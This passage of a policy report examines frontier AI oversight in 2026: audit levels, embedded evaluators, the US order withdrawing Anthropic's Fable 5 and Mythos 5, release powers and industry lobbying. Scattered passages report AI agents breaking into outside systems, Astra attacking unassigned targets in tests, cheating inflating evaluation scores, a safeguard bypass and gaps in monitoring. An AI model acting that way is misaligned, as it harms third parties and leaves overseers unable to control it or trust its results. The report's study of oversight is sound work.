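| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | Best current practice, and their proposed minimum for frontier AI |
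| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-2 audit could catch an honest mistake, such as the miscounted survey answer at Anthropic, or a claim with too little evidence, but it could not rule out that a company had hidden a whole set of test results. A government that suspected a developer of lying would need AAL-4, which nobody yet knows how to deliver. Brundage and colleagues want companies and donors to pay for research into the higher levels, including ways for software to analyse secrets too sensitive to hand over.

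They also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about a model could expire within days if the company retrained the model. Findings about things that change more slowly, such as who can overrule the safety team, could last longer. Auditors would review those periodically and re-examine the model after each major release or serious incident.

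### How evaluators moved inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access close to an employee's, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, the news agency ANI reported that month. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

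UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared the idea to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits the depth of access but not the authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, and the regulator that employs them can punish the bank.

Six days after the essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Brundage, and several people who run evaluation organisations and would gain work if companies agreed. They set five conditions:

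- **Independence:** evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.
- **Variety:** each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Companies can ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few interests, such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
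- **Protection:** companies do not retaliate for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive them.
- **Access:** evaluators see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff alone.

The last condition depends on staff being willing to talk. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information. They allegedly shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Over the summer, OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood into its offices for six days to examine the Hugging Face attack.

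Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". It told him this only verbally and gave no details, he wrote. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes Wang, who said the message to colleagues was that anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to such groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

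OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described in their public letter. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was still finalising contracts with outside assessors. It said it generally kept employment matters private, and it published no evidence.

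An outsider cannot tell who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, particularly if it is about to admit more outsiders. But staff who don't know which conversations might get them fired will say less to an evaluator, even if all three dismissals were justified. Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators would protect the company's secrets and its honest staff.

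### The fight over publication

In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a training method might explain why a model deceives its users and also be something a rival would want to copy.

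METR had already worked under such terms. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's June post on Sol. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and said the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

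On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

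OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that the access falls well short of what Altman had promised. The projects are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment will cover a single large training run. All three dismissed researchers also considered the terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

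| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could work covertly against their developer, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
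| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing public about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo also agreed not to publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This stops Apollo from reporting rumours as findings, but it also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of the report when no document supports it.

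OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It intends to give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks in early 2027, including information on how test results affect release decisions. It has also agreed in principle to a second METR assessment, if the two organizations can settle its scope.

### Who selects the evaluators and who pays them

The companies chose all of these evaluators. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should be competent and independent, for example by not owning its shares or taking its funding. METR fits that description, but Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture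 directly for the work. This arrangement breaks the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company, though Accenture may still do excellent work.

Goodfire's work with OpenAI raises a similar question. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Goodfire's reports will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like ordinary contract work. Such work can make models safer without giving the public an independent judgement of them.

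Among outside testers, METR has tried hardest to avoid company money. It is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and does not accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no compensation for its assessments, including its review of the Hugging Face attack. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly when factories no longer chose and paid them. Although donations let METR work without payment from AI companies, those companies still choose their assessors.

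Money also doesn't secure access for outside testers. Of the 15 model evaluations on METR's list from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were done in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models that anyone could download. METR relies on free use of the companies' models, and it describes this free use as significant. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw access to its models and records without breaking any promise about editorial control.

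In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the power to design an evaluation from control over the computing, data, funding and models it needs. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran the models themselves. Across the projects, evaluators who designed the work but did not control the resources it needed never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and covers only projects with good public records. METR is far richer than any of these projects, but it too can design its own tests and still needs somebody else's model.

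Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue more broadly that companies control the terms whether they invite an unpaid evaluator or hire a paid one. They want policymakers to separate who pays from who evaluates, and they outline a fund to do this. They also warn that embedding evaluators in companies may narrow evaluation to what matters to developers. A hospital or an employer needs to know whether a particular product works safely in its own setting, and a team inside Anthropic is not there to find that out. Chowdhury runs an evaluation company that could benefit from wider demand, but that does not make the point less valid.

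Laws could settle some of this by requiring companies to give access to evaluators they did not choose. Until then, a sensible reader of any outside assessment will check who selected the evaluator, who paid, what the evaluator could not see, and who could block publication.

### Objections to relying on outside testers

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website and has also committed to work at OpenAI. Its new funding will help, but the people best able to do this work can usually earn more at the companies they would examine.

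A small team of embedded evaluators can be useful without checking everything if it chooses its own targets and the company cannot predict them. Two people found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. Krell's objection is therefore not decisive, although such a team cannot honestly say that the parts of the company it did not check are safe.

The tests are immature. The Sol results varied from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating, and there is no agreed standard for which count is right. Two competent testers might reach opposite conclusions about the same model. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on one score, whether it comes from an outside tester or the company itself. OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) partly because older tests assessed how models answer questions,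 while newer models carry out long tasks with tools.

Giving outside testers wider access also creates more places from which confidential information can be stolen. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and attackers later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes that neither attack reached sensitive information. It sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026), but a non-profit is unlikely to withstand a hostile state better than a large AI company. Anthropic has reduced the risk by having METR work on Anthropic's computers and by withholding the design of its models. Evaluators who work inside the company may therefore pose less of a security risk than those who take documents away, although they also depend on the company more.

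A company can also use an evaluator's name as a seal of approval. If it announced that METR had tested a model before release, few readers would go on to read METR's warning about the limits of its work. The forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that testing also shifts the burden of proof onto outsiders. If a company may proceed until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, every gap in the outsider's access or skill helps the company. The post points out that AISI says its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety.

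The argument about the burden of proof is sound, but it concerns who decides and what happens by default, and evaluators control neither. A regulator could instead use the same METR report to block a release until the developer had answered METR's criticisms. Under the present agreements, METR can publish those criticisms, but the company can still release the model.

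## Who has decided whether a model is released?

Until June 2026, American developers decided for themselves whether to release a model. Since then, the US government has forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another company to limit who could use a third model.

### Three decisions by companies

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic warned that this ability made the model too risky to distribute widely, as Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). The company gave access only to organisations it had invited to join Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. By June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft.

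No law required Anthropic to hold the model back. The company decided how much risk was acceptable, assessed its own model, and chose who would get access. InfoQ (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity. The partners could check whether the flaws were real, but they had no say in whether everyone else should get the model, and their privileged access gave them some reason to favor the arrangement.

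On 9 June Anthropic released a version for general use, Fable 5. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. Government and private testers tried to break the new safeguards, but Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

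OpenAI also had to decide whether to release GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, according to a Reuters report that month, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its frontier safety framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at that level for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model, first to selected organisations and then more widely.

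OpenAI could do this because its threshold triggers safeguards but does not forbid release. The April 2025 version of the framework required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders decided whether they did, with advice from an internal safety group. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

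Outsiders learned only after Astra's release that an earlier version had attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated tests. Britain's AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out such an attack, which nobody had requested, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. They may be a poor guide to the public version, which has its safeguards on, but a customer deciding whether to let Astra work unsupervised would have wanted to know them.

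The same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is probably the best evidence that a company can restrain itself, because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product while competing for customers and investors. But OpenAI also had reasons besides its own standard to be careful, because over the summer its agents had broken into other organisations' systems and a senator had opened an investigation. The report gave no pass mark that GPT-6.1 had missed, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rival's model would have passed, or what OpenAI would have to change before releasing this one.

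### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 blocks most requests related to hacking and passes them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Given their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the researchers' report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both his account and the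 company's.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it not to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even inside the United States. The department gave no reason in the letter and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

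The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor, pointed out that the ban might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department exempted those employees two weeks later.

#### The legal basis

The letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

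The order applied well beyond those countries, covering a Canadian accountant equally. It also treated use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Someone using Fable 5 receives answers to questions, but never the model's weights.

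Legal writers disagreed about how serious these problems were. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible, partly because the export rules cover information needed to develop controlled products, and that information might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. But he also noted that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, which is why the House had passed a bill in January to extend them to it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

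#### What each side said about the danger

Sacks said the bypass gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials gave different reasons anonymously. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Another reported reason was fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the bypass, though The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cautions that this rests on unnamed sources. A company could address Sacks's concern about the bypass by repairing its safeguards, but it could not strengthen the government's defences.

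Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, gave the fullest official account when he testified to a House committee in July. He said the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law didn't require them to.

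Anthropic had objected from the start that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Its later tests supported its case, since several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same exploit code. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said this about the original safeguards, the department's own experts rated them much more highly than the order implied.

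A defender of the order could argue that officials had to act before anyone knew how far the bypass extended. Switching a model off for 18 days is disruptive but reversible, whereas a successful attack on a power grid might not be. This is a good argument for a short emergency power, but it would have applied just as well to other models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict them. He also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

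#### How the models came back

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to trusted partners, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government knew who would be using it. The letter also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

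The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. Its letter listed three commitments from Anthropic:

- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases;
- to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique. The company says the classifier does so more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give government testers computing power, help from its staff and earlier access to its most capable models.

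The department reserved the right to reimpose controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. The precise terms of the commitments are secret, so a customer cannot tell whether Anthropic is keeping them or how likely another shutdown is.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, had written to ask the department what evidence it required, whether it had tested other models against the same standard, what would persuade it to restore access, and who would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A published standard would have answered most of these questions before the order was issued.

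The episode shows that a government can overrule a frontier developer quickly, since the shutdown came only three days after the launch. The problem was that neither Anthropic nor its rivals could learn from the order how strong a safeguard has to be. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that any claim to control AI should come with a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. The directive included all of these except the number.

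In September a journalist asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whether he trusted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick replied, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company had "done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). This is a judgement about the company's cooperation, and it would be little help to an engineer deciding whether the next model is safe enough.

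### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. OpenAI's closest competitor had just lost its two best models, and OpenAI agreed to the request, although nobody had ordered it to. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) that Altman told OpenAI's staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that this was "not our preferred long term model".

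When a congressman later asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order.

It has since become hard to tell who makes these decisions. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that, in July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was choosing which organisations could use the latest models early. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that, as of 13 October, the framework for the voluntary process was still not public and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Anthropic had meanwhile released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for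 vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

A company can challenge an order in court, as the customer in Canada's case did, but not a request it agreed to. Informal pressure also lets both sides avoid blame if a limited release turns out to be unnecessary, because the government can say the company chose it and the company can say the government asked for it.

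### Powers that exist and powers on paper

The EU's AI Act sets out a formal procedure for the European Commission's power to restrict access to models, which has been in force since August. The Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, or it may begin with a structured dialogue and accept binding commitments instead. The provider normally has the right to be heard and to receive reasons, and it can go to the EU's courts. Of these protections, Anthropic had only access to a court on 12 June. But the Act says only that the Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate", so European developers also cannot look up how dangerous a model must be for them to lose access to the market.

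Anthropic's draft bill for Congress sets the threshold at an imminent risk of more than 50 people being killed or injured, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay published days before the June directive, and asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

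Under that bill, the government would have had to show a federal judge that the Amazon bypass created a real and near risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same things would have been a strong defence. The government might well have lost, and Anthropic presumably considered that when it wrote the draft.

The thresholds also define the size of the harm more clearly than how likely it must be. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, 20 times the bill's figure, but a judge could reasonably decide that a harm with a 0.1% chance of happening isn't imminent. Judges would have to work out an acceptable probability case by case unless Congress wrote one into the law.

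Geoffrey Hinton would instead require companies to supply evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible harms before putting it on the market. In an interview published on 3 November, he proposed an international authority modelled on medicines regulation, Libnanews reports. The comparison has a weakness, which Libnanews also raises, because a drug company tests a pill for a particular disease, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks and may connect it to new tools after its release. An approval would have to state the uses and conditions it covered.

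### Approving, blocking and withdrawing

These proposals rely on three kinds of power, which differ mainly in who has to prove what, and when.

| | Approval before release | Power to block a release | Withdrawal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Hinton's proposal | Anthropic's draft bill | The Commission's power; the June directive |
| Burden of proof | The company shows that the model is safe enough | The government shows that it is dangerous | The government shows that it is dangerous, with evidence from real use |
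| Delay | Every covered model waits | Only models that officials question wait | None, but customers may suddenly lose a product they depend on |
| Likelier mistake | Holding back safe models | Missing dangerous models that nobody reports | Acting after the harm |
| Smaller companies | Fees, paperwork and waiting weigh most on them | Little cost unless officials object | Little cost at first, but one order could ruin a firm with a single product |

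A made-up example shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose developers want to release 50 models in a year, 2 of which are dangerous. A review takes 30 days, catches 90% of dangerous models, and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones as dangerous.

If every model needs approval, an average of 0.2 dangerous models a year get through, and reviewers wrongly hold back 2.4 safe ones. The models wait a total of 1,500 days. The government could instead have only the power to block models, and review one only when somebody raises an alarm. If people raise alarms about 1 of the 2 dangerous models and 6 of the 48 safe ones, an average of 1.1 dangerous models get through, reviewers wrongly block 0.3 safe ones, and the total wait falls to 210 days.

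Requiring approval therefore keeps an additional 0.9 dangerous models a year off the market, but it also wrongly holds back about two more safe models and adds 1,290 days of delay. That looks worthwhile if the danger is an epidemic, but far out of proportion if it is a few embarrassing answers. A power to block protects almost as well as required approval when alarms are reliable, which depends on outside testers having access and companies having a duty to report.

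Drug regulators can err by approving harmful drugs or by delaying useful ones. In the early 1960s an American reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve thalidomide because there was too little evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and Congress then tightened the rules. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new rules harmed patients more than they helped, by keeping useful drugs from reaching them. Officials are blamed when a drug they approved harms people, but rarely when patients die waiting for one, because those patients are hard to identify. An AI licensing agency would probably become too cautious for the same reason, whereas a company deciding for itself would tend not to be cautious enough.

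Drug-style reviews would also be too slow for AI. The Food and Drug Administration usually aims to decide on a standard new drug application within about ten months of accepting it. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 12 weeks after Fable 5. A 30-day review, like the one in the bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler, fits this pace better if the agency has enough staff to finish on time.

A wait of even 30 days would hurt small developers most. A start-up with enough cash for six months would spend a sixth of it waiting, while a company with billions of dollars in revenue could keep selling its previous model. A law can reduce this burden by covering only models that cross a capability threshold, rather than all developers above a certain size. But a small company will eventually train a model that crosses the threshold, and that model would be just as dangerous as if a large company had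 trained it.

The choice should also depend on how a company releases its model. Anthropic was able to remove Fable 5 from use within hours on 12 June because the model runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. No order could remove a model from use once its weights are public, so a decision about such a model is only useful before release.

### Use inside the company

All three powers concern release, but a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was running inside the company, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. A rule that applied only when OpenAI released those models to the public would have prevented neither break-in.

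Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier ones include which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Companies partly recognise the danger. In August, for example, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters, though it wrote those controls itself. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models but allowed its American staff to keep using them.

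The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, could go further. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July after the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion article in CyberScoop, which expresses doubt that such switches would solve the problem. Someone would still have to decide when to use a switch, and a company's own employees are the people most likely to notice trouble inside it.

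Strict rules on release could make internal use more attractive. While waiting for approval, a developer could use its best model to write code and help train a successor, and might gain more from that than from selling the model. To see dangerous models early, a regulator would need to know when a company first used one at scale, whether or not the company planned to sell it.

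## How AI companies take part in writing the rules

AI companies take part in most of the drafting of laws on releasing models or using them internally. They comment on drafts, pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns, sit on standards committees and sometimes write whole bills. Drafters need much of what the companies tell them, because a rule about training runs or safety tests can fail on a detail that only a developer would notice. The records usually show what a company asked for and whether the text changed, but they seldom show why it did or didn't change.

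### Influence inside and outside the lobbying register

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, is based on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials discuss, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned companies' influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information officials receive. Seven mentioned deference to the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

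The experts worried mostly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The study is a good list of the channels of influence that well-placed people had noticed. However, it did not follow any rule from first draft to final version, and a channel mentioned by 15 people may matter less than one mentioned by seven.

Lobbying disclosures cover only the most visible of these channels. OpenAI reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from about $1.8 million the year before. Anthropic's figure rose from about $0.7 million to just over $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million, though it lobbies on many issues besides AI.

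Election spending is larger and supports both sides, so the total is a poor guide to which way it moves policy. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says it raised $125 million in 2025 to help candidates who favour light national rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stricter rules.

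Companies also offer legislators finished proposals. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, the same week Sam Altman met congressional leaders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint would write the main features of several state laws into federal law, strengthen the government's testing centre, CAISI, and then stop states from making their own rules. A single national standard would be convenient for OpenAI and any other company that sells nationwide, but it would prevent states from setting stricter rules. Anthropic released its draft bill the same month, and Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals.

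Influence over researchers is harder to measure. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* describes a statement, now with more than 1,000 signatories, that accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The Center, which led the statement, adds that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety organisations, and that these organisations hold back criticism for fear of losing funding. The claim about funders looks exaggerated, since the foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz has long been one of the field's biggest donors. But Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, so the worry about financial dependence is reasonable.

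### The drafting of Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for companies that make general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the work and write the code. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards against the most serious risks. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, and Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

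Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March, and the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline.

Developers had separate workshops with the chairs during the drafting of the Code. In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, alleged that this gave large technology companies a structural advantage. They said other participants mostly had written comments and crowded online meetings, where they could vote for questions they wanted answered. When the Commission set up the process, it had explained that the Code was mainly addressed to developers and that all participants would receive minutes of the workshops. The Act makes a similar distinction, letting the AI Office invite developers and national authorities to take part in drawing up codes,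 while civil society groups, academics and other businesses "may support the process".

Campaigners can learn from the minutes what a company said, but they can't respond before the chairs start writing. The AI Office could have kept the workshops and reduced this imbalance by giving critics a later session on the same points.

The text moved in both directions, as these four provisions show.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final Code |
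|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the first draft's list of systemic risks; optional in the third | Companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, but discrimination is not among the four risks they must always assess |
| Outside testing before release | Required in the third draft | Required, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified tester and found none |
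| Pirate websites | Third draft asked for reasonable efforts not to collect training data from them | Companies must exclude sites that courts or authorities have identified |
| Training data collected by others | Third draft asked companies to check how others had treated copyright | No such measure |

The draft's treatment of discrimination drew the strongest protest. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that making it optional to consider such risks was "dangerous, undemocratic". Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, left the process that month because the draft did too little about threats to reliable information.

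Companies also objected to the Code. Kent Walker of Google called it "a step in the wrong direction", and the trade association CCIA Europe opposed compulsory outside assessments, which stayed in the final text. Meta refused to sign. The American government, speaking partly for American companies, wrote to the Commission against the Code in April 2025, which put further pressure on the chairs.

### Seats on the standards committee

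European technical standards get less attention than the Code. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to have met the corresponding part of the AI Act, so the people who write the standard decide much of what the law means in practice. JTC 21, a joint committee of Europe's two main standards organisations, drafts these standards.

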